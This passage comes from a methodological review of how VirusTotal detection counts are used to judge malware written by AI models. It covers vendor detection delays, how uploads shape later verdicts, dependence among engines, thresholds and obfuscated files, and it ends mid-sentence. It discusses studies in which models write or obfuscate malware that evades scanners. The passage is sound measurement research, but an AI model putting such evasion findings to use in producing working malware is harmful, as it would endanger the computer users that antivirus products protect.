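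These delays complicate any comparison between known malware and a model's rewrite of it. In *SecRL-Prune*, for example, detections fell from 28 for the original to 9 for the rewrite. Vendors had had time to write signatures for the original, but the rewrite was new. A second scan a month later would show how much of the drop remained.

### Newer evidence

The engine data in both studies are now seven to nine years old, and the list of engines has changed since. *Maat* (2020), a study of how to label Android apps from VirusTotal reports, argues that such changes alone make fixed thresholds unsustainable, because the same count comes from a different group of scanners. The engines with the most flips in 2019 may no longer have the most, and detection delays may also have changed. The conditions behind the flips remain, since vendors still release frequent updates.

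Later work supports the general finding. Wang and colleagues (2023) measured label changes in millions of samples, far more than Zhu's group, which had followed a single day's intake of Windows files. In *After the Party*, a study of security scanning for AI agents' add-on skills, Xiong and Zhang (2026) treat as established that scanner verdicts disagree, shift over time and depend on thresholds.

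One recent dataset seems to show that verdicts rarely change. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They labelled an app benign if it had no detections and malware if it had four or more, and discarded the rest. Of the 44,383 malware samples from 2013, only 24 (0.05%) had since become benign.

This result is compatible with millions of flips, because an app must lose every one of at least four detections to move from malware to benign under these rules. An app that falls from ten detections to two does not count as benign. The figure also describes old apps moving from malware to benign, whereas new malware is more likely to go from no detections to several. Haque and colleagues therefore give good reason to trust that an old file with a clear malware label will keep it, but little reason to trust a first-day "benign" label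 on code that a model has just written.

### How uploading a file changes later verdicts

Uploading a file to VirusTotal may itself change later verdicts, because VirusTotal shares uploaded files with antivirus vendors. A vendor can analyse a new file, write a signature for it and distribute that signature in an update. The vendor's engine may then flag the file and similar files on the next scan.

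Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, tracked how files spread after being uploaded to security services. They built harmless but suspicious-looking programs that contacted the researchers' server whenever someone ran them. They submitted a unique copy to each of 30 services, including antivirus companies, sandboxes and platforms that collect samples. Twenty of the 30 copies were eventually run, and the first run almost always came within half an hour. Most of the services did not share what they received, and sharing was often delayed by hours or days. But the copy sent to one large platform was run 507 times and reached 37 other groups of machines, which the researchers believe mostly belong to separate organisations.

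These results show that uploading a file could change its verdict, but not how often it does, because running a program does not always lead to a new signature for it. The two older studies cannot show how often this happens either. Botacin and colleagues were the first to submit most of their Brazilian samples, so their own uploads may have prompted some of the detections they later counted. To measure this effect, they would have needed to hold back a matching set of files from VirusTotal until day 30. If those files then had fewer detections than the uploaded ones, the difference would be an estimate of the effect of uploading.

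In *ALIBI*, a study of how false text inside a program can mislead language models that analyse malware, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) did not submit active malicious payloads to VirusTotal or similar services. They present this as an ethical precaution, but it also protected their measurements. As a result, their antivirus comparison covers only Windows Defender, which they ran in their own research environment.

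For an evaluator of AI systems, the greater risk is that testing one model affects another's results. Hortea and colleagues found that programs a single model wrote in response to the same request can be similar enough to share signatures. If the same holds across models, a vendor that receives the first model's programs in January may have signatures that match the second model's programs when they are tested in June.

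### Two equal models, scanned five months apart

Suppose models A and B each write 100 working malicious programs in January, and the two sets are equally hard to detect. An evaluator uploads A's programs immediately. Twenty are flagged by at least one engine, and the other 80 go undetected. The evaluator does not upload B's programs until June.

By then the engines have changed. Suppose that updates prompted by unrelated malware would, on their own, have raised the number flagged from 20 to 40 for either set. Vendors have also had A's programs for five months. The signatures they wrote for them catch another 30 of A's programs and, because the sets are similar, another 15 of B's. The numbers are invented, but each step follows a route described above:

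| | Undetected in January | Undetected in June |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (first uploaded in January) | 80 | 30 |
| Model B (first uploaded in June) | not scanned | 45 |

Models A and B are equally able, but comparing the first scan of each set makes A look stealthier, with 80 undetected programs to B's 45. Rescanning A's programs in June, so that both results have the same date, makes B look stealthier, with 45 undetected programs to A's 30.

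The evaluator could have avoided the problem by uploading both sets for the first time on the same day, in mixed order. This would have given 80 undetected programs for each model in January, or 60 for each in June if vendors had seen neither set before. The ranking would be correct on either date, but the percentage of undetected programs would still depend on the date.

This solution is not available when model B is released months after A's results were published. The evaluator can generate new programs with A and upload them alongside B's, but A's new programs will probably resemble the ones that vendors already have. A would then be at a disadvantage because it was tested first.

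## Do the engines reach their verdicts independently?

Vendors learn from one another's verdicts as well as from uploaded files, so one engine's mistake can spread to others. A count of 15 detections may therefore represent far fewer than 15 separate judgements. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which people planted a false detection of a harmless file and waited to see whether other engines would copy it.

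### How a false detection spreads

A German computer magazine ran an early version of this experiment with help from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, which describes it in *On the way to better testing* on its research site, Securelist. The magazine made a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it.

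In 2010 Kaspersky repeated the experiment with more files. Its staff made 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over a few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files that Kaspersky had falsely detected.

If engines had also flagged the other ten files, their own heuristics would have been a likelier cause than Kaspersky's verdict. In its article, the company doesn't report the result for these files, and it concedes that aggressive heuristics probably produced some of the detections. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015) quotes a forum post attributed to Eugene Kaspersky, the company's chief executive. According to the post, other engines flagged only the files that Kaspersky flagged, and Kaspersky's names for them spread too. That would make Kaspersky's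 influence the main explanation, but the quotation is second-hand and seems to merge the two experiments.

Securelist blames the way testers compared antivirus products. Some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, so testers treated a file as malware if several engines flagged it. A product that correctly ignored a harmless file then appeared to have missed malware. Vendors that wanted good scores therefore had a reason to flag whatever their rivals flagged. Using detection counts as ground truth helped make the engines less independent and the counts less useful. In a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, researchers from Kaspersky and its competitor ESET agreed that such cascades of false positives can seriously bias comparative tests.

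In March 2010 the antivirus company Panda released a small, harmless program that let customers test their connection to its servers, and deliberately set its own engine to flag the program. According to Panda Security's *automated false positives*, Kaspersky's engine flagged it on 20 March as "Backdoor.Win32.Bredolab.djl". Bredolab was a real malware family unrelated to the program. By 15 May, Panda had listed detections from 22 more engines, of which 14 used the name Bredolab and two kept the suffix "djl".

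The shared name is stronger evidence of influence than the dates. Many engines might independently find an unfamiliar program suspicious, but they are unlikely to choose the same wrong family name by chance. Authentium and F-Prot also both reported "W32/Backdoor2.GXIM" on the same date, and two McAfee products reported "Bredolab!j", so even without Kaspersky's influence, the 22 detections were not 22 separate judgements.

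Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web ran a different test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at once, and a week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web never had. Sharov took this as evidence that many products follow others. But nobody had planted a detection for the first seven to copy, so they must have flagged the files for another reason, presumably heuristics. The later products may have followed the first seven, or their vendors may have examined the files and made the same mistake.

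In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky of tricking rivals into flagging harmless files. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false".

An error can also spread without any vendor copying another. Kaspersky Lab says that in 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false detections at several companies, including Kaspersky. In March 2013 Microsoft's engine quarantined genuine printer software. According to a Reuters passage reproduced on Schneier on Security, Microsoft's antimalware research director traced the mistake to a doctored copy of the software that Microsoft had previously ruled malicious. Any vendor that received the same copy could have made the same mistake separately.

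All these cases are more than ten years old, and VirusTotal's 2016 reminder not to copy signatures without checking them may have reduced the problem. Other sources of dependence are easier to confirm today because vendors disclose many of them.

### Why engines agree

Some products run the same engine under licence. In *MalDICT*, a collection of malware datasets labelled from VirusTotal reports, Joyce, Raff and colleagues (2023) identified 11 products that use the Bitdefender engine to varying degrees, often alongside their own technology. ALYac and Qihoo 360 each use several outside engines. The researchers looked for products that format malware names in similar ways, then checked each suspected link against public information.

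AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2015* (2015) explains that a product with a licensed engine may still raise more or fewer false alarms than the original. The licensee may choose different settings, add its own list of safe files or receive new signatures later.

Common ownership has a similar effect. Meng and colleagues note that Avast, K7, Symantec and Trend Micro each supply two engines to VirusTotal. Separate companies may also rely on the same lists of known malware or receive the same uploads from VirusTotal. They could then flag a file within days of each other without looking at each other's verdicts.

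Engines also agree when they are right. Suppose two engines each classify 90% of files correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of files and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If half of the files are malicious and each engine is equally accurate on both kinds, the correlation between their verdicts will be 0.64, although neither influences the other. To show dependence, a researcher needs files already known to be malicious or harmless, and must check whether the engines make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. The planted files were useful partly because everyone involved knew they were harmless.

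Sharing verdicts can be sensible for a vendor. Securelist says antivirus companies have scanned suspicious files with one another's products for years, and that ten matching detections give an analyst somewhere to start. Panda Security wrote in 2010 that vendors faced tens of thousands of new malware variants a day. A company that trusted its rivals' verdicts could protect customers from more of these variants than one that checked every file itself. But a researcher who counts those verdicts may count one company's analysis several times.

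In their paper on ClarAVy, a tool that labels malware from antivirus results, Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025) list licensing, common ownership and copying as the leading causes of dependence between engines. They say that other factors also seem to contribute but are poorly understood.

### Verdicts that change together

Zhu and colleagues used their year of daily scans to find engines whose verdicts changed together. For each file and engine, they cut the string of daily 1s (detections) and 0s into seven-day blocks. They described each block with four numbers: the changes from 0 to 1, the changes from 1 to 0, the longest run of 1s and the longest run of 0s. The week 0100000, for example, becomes 1, 1, 1, 5.

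For each file, they then joined each engine's numbers for all the weeks into one list and compared the lists for two engines using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. They averaged the results over all files to get the similarity of the two engines.

The blocks preserve information about timing. Suppose three engines each flag a file for one day in a two-week period, the first on day 2, the second on day 3 and the third on day 10. Simply counting the digits that differ would give a difference of 2 between the first engine and either of the others. With weekly blocks, the first engine has a similarity of 0.995 to the second and 0.871 to the third.

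Using a strict cutoff, equivalent to a similarity of about 0.99, the researchers found five groups containing 16 of the 65 engines:

| Engines in the group | Known connection |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, GData, MicroWorld-eScan, ESET-NOD32 | Bitdefender licenses its engine to other vendors |
| Microsoft, McAfee, McAfee-GW-Edition, Cyren | The two McAfee products had the same owner |
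| Kaspersky, ZoneAlarm | ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine |
| Avast, AVG | The companies merged in 2016 |
| K7AntiVirus, K7GW | Both came from K7 |

Within the group of six, an average pair of engines had nearly identical sequences on 14,147 files, or 98% of the main set. About half of the files had no detections on the first day, and some of the matches occurred only because neither engine detected the file all year. But the average pair failed to match on only 276 files, and even if all of them were among the 7,197 files with a first-day detection, the pair would still match on 96% of the 7,197.

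Engines that agree this closely may not share technology. Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren were separate companies, yet pairs in their group matched on 97% of files. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,071 Android apps, ESET-NOD32 dropped out of the group of six while the other five stayed together. Products that shared an engine would probably agree on both kinds of file, so ESET's agreement with the others on Windows programs may have had another cause, such as correct detection of the same malware.

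Many engines are not near-copies of one another. Even with a much looser cutoff, equivalent to a similarity of about 0.8, only 28 of the 65 engines joined a group.

### Does one engine follow another?

Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of influence between engines by adapting a model from research on social networks. If engine B changed its verdict on a file within seven days after engine A made the same change, they counted one case of influence from A to B. They divided these cases by A's total number of changes to get a score, treating new and withdrawn detections separately. If A newly flagged 100 files and B newly flagged 40 of them within a week after A did, the score from A to B would be 0.4.

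Four engines (AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit) followed changes by nearly all the others, but no engine led all the rest. The researchers tried a second version of the model, in which one engine adopts a verdict that another has already held for seven days. This kind of influence was generally weak, although stronger for new detections than for withdrawn ones.

When one vendor changes a verdict after another does, the first change did not necessarily cause the second. Zhu and colleagues point out that two vendors may respond to the same outside blacklist at different speeds. The slower vendor would then seem to follow the faster one, even if it never saw the faster one's verdicts.

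The score also counts coincidences. AegisLab changed its verdict about 25 times per file on average, and an engine that changes so often will sometimes do so by chance in the week after another engine's change. A fairer test would shuffle the dates of B's changes many times and check whether the real score was higher than the shuffled ones. The leaders and followers also differed by file type, since the four most influenced engines all became influencers on Android apps.

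*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition*, a later study, cites Zhu's group as finding that copying is widespread, but the group's own claim was weaker.

More detailed results can help separate the causes of matching verdicts. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022), which examined scanners of web addresses, notes that copying should produce the same pattern of verdicts after a delay, but that scanners relying on similar features will also show similar patterns. It therefore compares the specific category each scanner assigns. Two scanners that flag the same addresses but categorise them differently may be using independent methods. The repeated name Bredolab was informative because it also gave more detail than a verdict alone.

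### Relationships that do not last

Agreement between engines can also change quickly. In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) used 25 million VirusTotal reports from scans between 2006 and 2016 to calculate how often each pair among 93 engines gave the same verdict. They then looked for simple patterns in the table of agreement rates. Each pattern gives every engine one number, and the product of two engines' numbers is the pattern's contribution to their agreement.

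Sixteen such patterns explained about 61% of the agreement in the whole dataset. When the patterns were allowed to vary from month to month, they explained 74% on average. Joyce and colleagues attribute the explained part to direct links between engines, such as copying and licensing, and conclude that these links cannot account for the rest.

Independent engines can produce the same kind of pattern as the study found, so the 61% figure does not estimate how much agreement comes from copying or licensing. Suppose all the files are malware, and two engines detect shares *a* and *b* of them with unrelated mistakes. They agree on a file with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Each term is a product of one number per engine, which is the same form as the patterns in the study. Some of the explained agreement may therefore be correct detection.

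The evidence that relationships between engines change is more convincing. Between January and February 2009, 14 engines left VirusTotal and the average agreement rose from 0.58 to 0.68. At other times the average changed sharply even though the list of engines stayed the same. The links among many engines shifted simultaneously in April and May 2011, and again from July 2014 into 2015, for reasons that Joyce and colleagues could not identify. They recommend treating labels from those periods as suspect. A researcher who groups engines using Zhu's results from 2018 and 2019 may also be using relationships that no longer hold.

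### How many votes is a count worth?

Statisticians have a simple way to express the cost of dependence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly. For *n* votes in which every pair has the same correlation, ρ, the standard formula is:

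effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The effective number of votes follows from the variance of their average, which measures how much the average would vary if the vote were repeated. If *n* votes are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent votes that would give this same variance.

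With 70 engines and a correlation of 0.3, it is 70 / (1 + 69 × 0.3), or about 3.2. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective votes from 10 engines | Effective votes from 70 engines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 15.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, going from 10 engines to 70 adds only the equivalent of about half an independent vote. The total can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3, with any number of engines. Having so few independent votes makes a detection rate less certain. If 20 of 70 engines flag a file, the rate is 29%. Its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, would be about 5 percentage points with 70 independent votes but about 25 points with the equivalent of 3.2.

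The formula assumes that all votes have the same variance and weight, and that every pair is equally correlated. In practice, some engines are near-copies of each other, while others have little connection. When the correlations differ, one can use their average. If 11 of the 70 engines always gave the same verdict and the other 59 were fully independent, the average correlation would be only 0.02, but the effective number of votes would drop to 27.

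The correlation in the formula also has to be calculated from files of the same kind, either all malicious or all harmless. In a mixture of both, correct detections will make the engines look more dependent than they are, as with the two engines whose verdicts had a correlation of 0.64. The formula covers only scatter in the verdicts, not a bias that the engines share. If all the engines tend to mistake a certain kind of harmless program for malware, even 70 otherwise independent votes will produce the wrong answer for those programs.

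### When one mistake looks like consensus

These problems affect the two uses of detection counts in AI studies differently. *RedCode* treats a detection as evidence that the model wrote real malware. If a model writes a harmless program and the Bitdefender engine wrongly flags it, up to 11 products could repeat that mistake on the first day, enough to pass a threshold of eight. Agreement among independent engines would be much better evidence. If five products each wrongly flag 2% of harmless files and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will flag about three harmless files in a billion. If they all run the same engine with the same settings, all five will flag one in 50.

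In studies of evasion, the same dependence exaggerates success. If a licensed engine misses a malicious program, each product that relies on it may add another "undetected" verdict. The 1,300 *MalTool* programs with no detections therefore did not each defeat about seventy separate defences. Dependence can also magnify the effect of a small change to a file. *SecRL-Prune*'s JavaScript script lost eight detections when a model rewrote it, but the count alone doesn't show whether they came from eight independent engines or mostly from one signature that several products shared.

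Low detection counts are especially hard to interpret. The median *MalGEN* sample drew between three and five detections, fewer than the number of engines in Zhu's largest group, so for some samples all the detections could reflect a single decision.

Waiting for more verdicts may not help. Licensed engines can agree on the day of a scan, but copied detections take longer to appear, and in the planted experiments they spread over days or months. If an evaluator rescans a model's program after a month and its count has risen from 2 to 12, some of the ten new vendors may have copied one of the first two verdicts rather than confirmed that the program is malicious. Repetition of an unusual name from the first scan is a warning sign of copying, although different names do not prove independence.

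The files in an AI study can be related too, as Hortea and colleagues found with one model's programs. If a vendor writes a mistaken signature for one harmless program, its engine may flag dozens of similar ones, and other vendors may then adopt the detection. Scanning 100 such programs with 70 engines would return 7,000 verdicts, but a few decisions might account for most of the detections. If evaluators publish each engine's name and its result for each file, as well as the counts, others can look for related detections.

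## How much does the choice of threshold decide the result?

The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two AI models even when the scan results stay the same. Suppose models A and B each write five malicious programs. A's programs have detection counts of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, and B's have 0, 0, 0, 12 and 20. With a threshold of one detection, all five of A's programs count as detected, compared with two of B's. With a threshold of three, none of A's programs count as detected, while the same two of B's still do.

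| Threshold (*t*) | Model A: labelled malicious | Model B: labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 3 to 12 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 13 to 20 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At a threshold of 1, B looks stealthier, because three of its programs escape detection and none of A's do. At a threshold of 10, A looks stealthier, because all five of its programs escape. An evaluator who treats detections as proof of real malware, as *RedCode* does, would reverse both rankings.

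Averages don't settle which model ranks higher, because B has the higher mean count (6.4 against 1.4) but A has the higher median (1 against 0). The mean count is the sum of *S*(*t*) over all thresholds from 1 up, where *S*(*t*) is the share of a model's files with at least *t* detections. For A this is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. For B it is 12 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.2 = 6.4, mostly from thresholds that none of A's files reach.

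A ranking of two models is independent of the threshold only if one model's share is at least as high as the other's at every threshold. A result of no detections is also independent of the threshold. None of the 1,300 standalone programs in *MalTool* was detected at a threshold of 1, so none would be at any higher threshold.

### What researchers choose

In their survey of 115 papers from 2008 to 2018, Zhu and colleagues found 22 that used VirusTotal without clearly describing how they processed its results. Of the other 93, 82 used a threshold:

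| Rule for calling a file malicious | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least 1 detection | 50 |
| At least 2, 3 or 4 detections | 9 |
| At least 5 detections or more | 15 |
| A minimum share of the engines | 8 |

Two papers required 40 detections. Ten papers relied on a few engines that the researchers considered reputable, but the lists differed. Only two of the five engines on one paper's list appeared on another's. Researchers usually picked their thresholds or engines by hand without testing the choice. Most also used a single snapshot, so they could not tell whether their labels would change over time.

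Thresholds of 1 seem to have become less common. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) reports that most papers use a threshold between 2 and 4, and adopts 4 itself. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 527 papers on Android malware detection and identified 42 datasets. Seven of these used a threshold of 2, twenty used a higher threshold or a mixture of methods, and twelve used other criteria. There is still no standard threshold, and few studies report results at more than one. *Scaling Up* (2025), a study of repackaged Android apps, is an exception. It labels an app as malware at two detections, then repeats its accuracy tests at five and ten.

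A threshold of 1 is the strictest choice in a study of evasion such as *MalTool*, because a single detection counts as a failure to evade, but it is the most lenient choice in a study that treats detections as proof of malware.

### Which labels last

Zhu and colleagues used their year of daily scans to test how often a label changes at each threshold. They counted the files, out of 14,423, that had both labels at some point during the 396 days:

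| Threshold | Always benign | Always malicious | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 49.0% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 48.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 53.3% | 16.5% | 30.2% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 brings a large improvement because 5,623 files, 39% of the set, drew a detection at some time but never two in the same day's scan. Counting these files as benign raised the number that were always benign from 1,352 to 6,975. Many of their detections were brief flips, known as hazards. After the researchers removed hazards, the share of files with a changing label at a threshold of 1 dropped from 41.6% to 14.3%.

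The share stayed below 10% for every threshold from 2 to 31, then rose to 45% at a threshold of 50. Many malicious files were presumably flagged by around 40 or 50 of the 65 engines, so a few changed verdicts could move them across a threshold in that range.

A label is unstable when a file's detection count is close to the threshold, so these percentages depend on the files as well as on the threshold. Few files in this set can have hovered between 2 and 31 detections, because otherwise more labels would have changed. AI-written code may be different, since the median *MalGEN* sample had between three and five detections. A threshold of 4 would fall in the middle of that distribution, where a label can change if one engine changes its verdict.

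### Stable labels that are wrong

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that a stable label is not necessarily correct. With 65 engines, for example, a threshold of 66 would give perfectly stable labels, but all malware would be labelled benign because no file could reach the threshold.

*Maat* describes a student on a practical course who repackaged K9 Mail, an open-source email app, as ransomware. Over the next three years, every engine on VirusTotal continued to report the repackaged app as benign, even after new scans, so no threshold would have produced the correct label.

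A wrong malicious label can be just as stable. When several products share an engine that wrongly flags a harmless program, they may keep its detection count above a threshold of 2 or 4 until the engine's vendor corrects the mistake.

Some labels would change if the apps were scanned again. *Maat* compares two nearly identical versions of a loan calculator app. In scans from 2013, 14 of 60 engines flagged one version and none flagged the other, so a published dataset listed the first as malicious and the second as benign. When the researchers rescanned both in 2018, 17 engines flagged each. By April 2019, fewer than 20% of engines flagged either version. A threshold of 1 would then label both malicious, while requiring half the engines, as another well-known dataset did, would label both benign.

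### Thresholds tested on known files

To find out which thresholds give correct labels, Zhu and colleagues used the 356 files they had made. They first combined the 120 obfuscated ransomware programs with the 156 ordinary harmless programs. Any threshold from 2 to 15 gave good precision and recall on this set.

When the 80 obfuscated harmless programs replaced the ordinary ones, no threshold worked well, because many engines flag obfuscated programs even when they are harmless. Precision reached 95% only at thresholds between about 45 and 55, where recall was about half. Using only the nine engines that earlier papers had considered reputable barely helped, since raising precision above 90% still reduced recall by about half.

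Even the 95% precision is inflated, because malware made up 60% of this test set. Catching 60 of the 120 malicious programs at that precision means wrongly flagging about 3 of the 80 harmless ones, or about 4%. In a collection of 100 malicious and 900 harmless programs, all obfuscated, the same error rates would give 50 correct detections and about 34 false ones, reducing precision to about 60%.

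The successful range of 2 to 15 may not suit new malware. Before the obfuscation, 49 to 56 of the 65 engines had detected each of the original ransomware programs, and new malware usually has far fewer detections. Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, analysed 200 apps by hand, half of them developed in 2019. Malicious apps in the older half averaged about 15 to 20 detections, but those from 2019 averaged about seven. Benign apps had almost none. Thresholds from 3 to 6 worked best across both halves, and a threshold of 15 would have missed most of the newer malware.

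Some kinds of file may have no good threshold. *From Attachments to SEO* (2023) compared detection counts for harmless PDFs and "clickbait" PDFs, which lure readers into following malicious links. Without the two largest groups of clickbait files, the counts overlapped so much that the two kinds were hard to separate. For web addresses, *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* recommends identifying the type of attack and then choosing a threshold to suit it.

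### Why the best threshold moves

Even a threshold that once gave accurate labels may stop doing so when VirusTotal changes its engines or their versions, which is why *Maat* rejects fixed thresholds. Salem shows how quickly this can happen. VirusTotal scanned the ten malicious apps from 2019 on 27 September of that year and again on 8 November. The published counts give the number of apps that each threshold would have caught:

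| Threshold | 27 September | 8 November |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Over the same six weeks, recall fell at a threshold of 4, rose at 10 and stayed the same at 1. The number of engines detecting one app fell from five to three because ESET-NOD32, Fortinet and Ikarus, which had all detected it, were missing from the second report, while another engine had begun to detect it. A second app's count fell from six to one because its later report lacked the same three engines and Yandex, and a fifth engine no longer detected it. Ikarus and Fortinet also appeared in other apps' reports for the first time, which raised those apps' counts. Salem could not explain why VirusTotal had added engines to some reports and removed them from others.

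At a threshold of 4, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Two apps account for the whole drop, so the experiment shows that labels can become less accurate within weeks, but only roughly by how much.

The best threshold also depends on the age of the files. *Maat* found that the most accurate threshold for about 48,700 older apps was between 10 and 13 engines, depending on the scan date. These thresholds could not accurately label the 2019 apps. They were high partly because of how the older apps were selected. The malicious apps had originally qualified because at least half of the engines flagged them, and the benign apps because none did, so a threshold in the wide gap between the two groups was bound to do well.

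Salem therefore recommends finding the best threshold again before each study. A researcher would rescan a set of apps already known to be malicious or benign, try every threshold from 1 to 60 and keep the most accurate. The set needs to include recent malware, and people have to label the apps by hand. If the researcher instead labels them with a threshold, such as 5, then 5 will come out as the most accurate.

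### Four detections or two?

Bragança and colleagues recommend labelling an Android app as malware if at least four engines detect it, and they use this rule for the *MH-1M* dataset. They had earlier built eight versions of a dataset, with thresholds from 1 to 8, and trained a machine-learning classifier on each. Higher thresholds made the labels more trustworthy but considerably reduced recall, and a threshold of four gave the best overall performance.

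This experiment measured how well a classifier could predict labels derived from detection counts, without checking whether the apps were actually malicious. A classifier can score well because the labels are correct or because it has learned patterns in the engines' verdicts, including their mistakes. The result supports a threshold of four as a convenient choice for training classifiers on Android apps, but does not show that apps with four detections are malicious.

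Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2. They point out that the threshold also determines which malware enters a study, because researchers often discard files that have some detections but fewer than the threshold. In AndroZoo, a large collection of Android apps, a threshold of 4 excludes more than 56% of the apps with at least one detection. An AI evaluation that discarded such files, as Haque and colleagues did for *LAMDA*, could lose a large share of its samples, including those on which the engines disagree most.

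Chow and colleagues rebuilt a dataset that had used a threshold of 15 and retested a malware classifier on it. The classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84 on the original data, 0.83 at a threshold of 4 and 0.77 at a threshold of 2. In the last 18 months of the data, the scores were further apart, at 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68. On a second dataset, changing the threshold made no clear difference to the average score.

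The argument for a threshold of two is that it keeps more of the malware population and that earlier research found it to be the lowest threshold with stable labels. But a lower score at this threshold could mean either that the added apps are real malware that is harder to recognise, or that some are harmless apps with false detections. Finding out which would require files already known to be malicious or harmless.

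The choice of threshold can decide whether a detection method looks worth pursuing. Salem trained the same Android malware detector on the same apps, using labels from several thresholds. A researcher might consider the method promising if four engines had to flag an app for it to count as malware, but abandon it if half of the engines had to.

### How many engines answered?

A percentage threshold does not solve the problem of a changing list of engines, because the percentage depends on how many engines return a verdict. Suppose a study's threshold is 25%, and 16 of 70 engines (23%) flag a file. The study labels the file benign. In the next scan, ten engines time out and the others return the same verdicts as before. If none of the ten had flagged the file, the rate rises to 16 of 60 (27%), and the label changes to malicious without any new detections. If all ten had flagged it, the rate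 falls to 6 of 60 (10%). A fixed threshold of 10 detections would label the file malicious in the original scan, and the file would keep that label in the first case but lose it in the second.

Researchers can at least publish the counts behind the detection percentage. *MH-1M* records separately how many engines flagged each app, how many did not detect it and how many failed to analyse it, so readers can calculate the percentage with or without the failures.

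These records do not show whether an engine that returned a verdict was suited to the file. Salem found that the Bitdefender engine on VirusTotal, which appeared to be an old version made for Windows, detected none of the malicious apps in the hand-labelled sets. Bitdefender's own Android app detected more than half of the malicious apps in the older set and two of the ten from 2019. The VirusTotal engine still counted as having examined the apps and found nothing, which lowered the apps' detection rates.

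## Do engines judge what a program does or how it looks?

An engine can reach the wrong verdict if it reacts to a file's appearance instead of its effects. Nearly all engines use static analysis, so they infer what a program does from what its file contains. Researchers have tested that inference by disguising harmless programs and disabling malicious ones, then checking whether the verdicts changed.

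### Harmless programs in disguise

Zhu and colleagues made the 80 obfuscated harmless programs from a sorting program they wrote and a Windows text editor, using the same two tools that they used on the ransomware. Software companies also obfuscate their code to protect it from copying and to guard sensitive functions such as payments, so obfuscation is not in itself a sign of malice.

About 75% of the engines flagged at least one of the 80 disguised programs, and about 25% flagged more than 70% of them. The 156 ordinary, undisguised programs drew almost no false positives. The two sets contained different programs, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but a sorting program contains little besides the disguise that an engine could flag.

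Some of the engines with no false positives rarely flagged anything, even the ransomware. An engine's record on harmless files therefore means little without its record on malicious ones. Suppose an engine flags 95% of obfuscated malware and 90% of obfuscated harmless programs. If an obfuscated file is equally likely to be malicious or harmless, a detection raises the probability of malware from 50% to only 51% (95 ÷ 185). If the engine instead flags 90% of the malware and 10% of the harmless programs, a detection raises the probability to 90%.

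Zhu's group found that AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec flagged most of the obfuscated malware, but also most of the obfuscated harmless programs. Jiangmin, Zillya and Kaspersky detected most of the malware with relatively few false alarms. An engine's reputation was a poor guide to its accuracy, which helps explain why counting only nine well-regarded engines barely improved the labels.

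These results date from 2019 and cover only two harmless programs and two tools, so an engine's high false-positive rate may come from one or two rules applied to many similar files. Such a rule may even serve customers well, because flagging every file from a tool will rarely hurt anyone if nearly all the files the vendor sees from it are malware.

The mix of files is different in an AI evaluation, because a model told to disguise its code will also disguise the programs that don't work. A broken program may then get as many detections as a working one, and an evaluator who treats detections as a sign of real malware would credit the model for both. Detections rose when *LLMalMorph* had a model obfuscate part of Exeinfector, which fits this pattern.

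### The same products on a desktop computer

The desktop products that people install might be as quick to flag obfuscated files as the engines on VirusTotal. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 36 vendors that had both a desktop product and an engine on VirusTotal. They installed each desktop product on its own virtual Windows 10 machine and scanned all the test files on four different days. They disconnected the machines from the internet so that the products could not consult their vendors' servers.

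Every one of the 36 products disagreed with its VirusTotal version on some files. On average, the verdicts differed at these rates:

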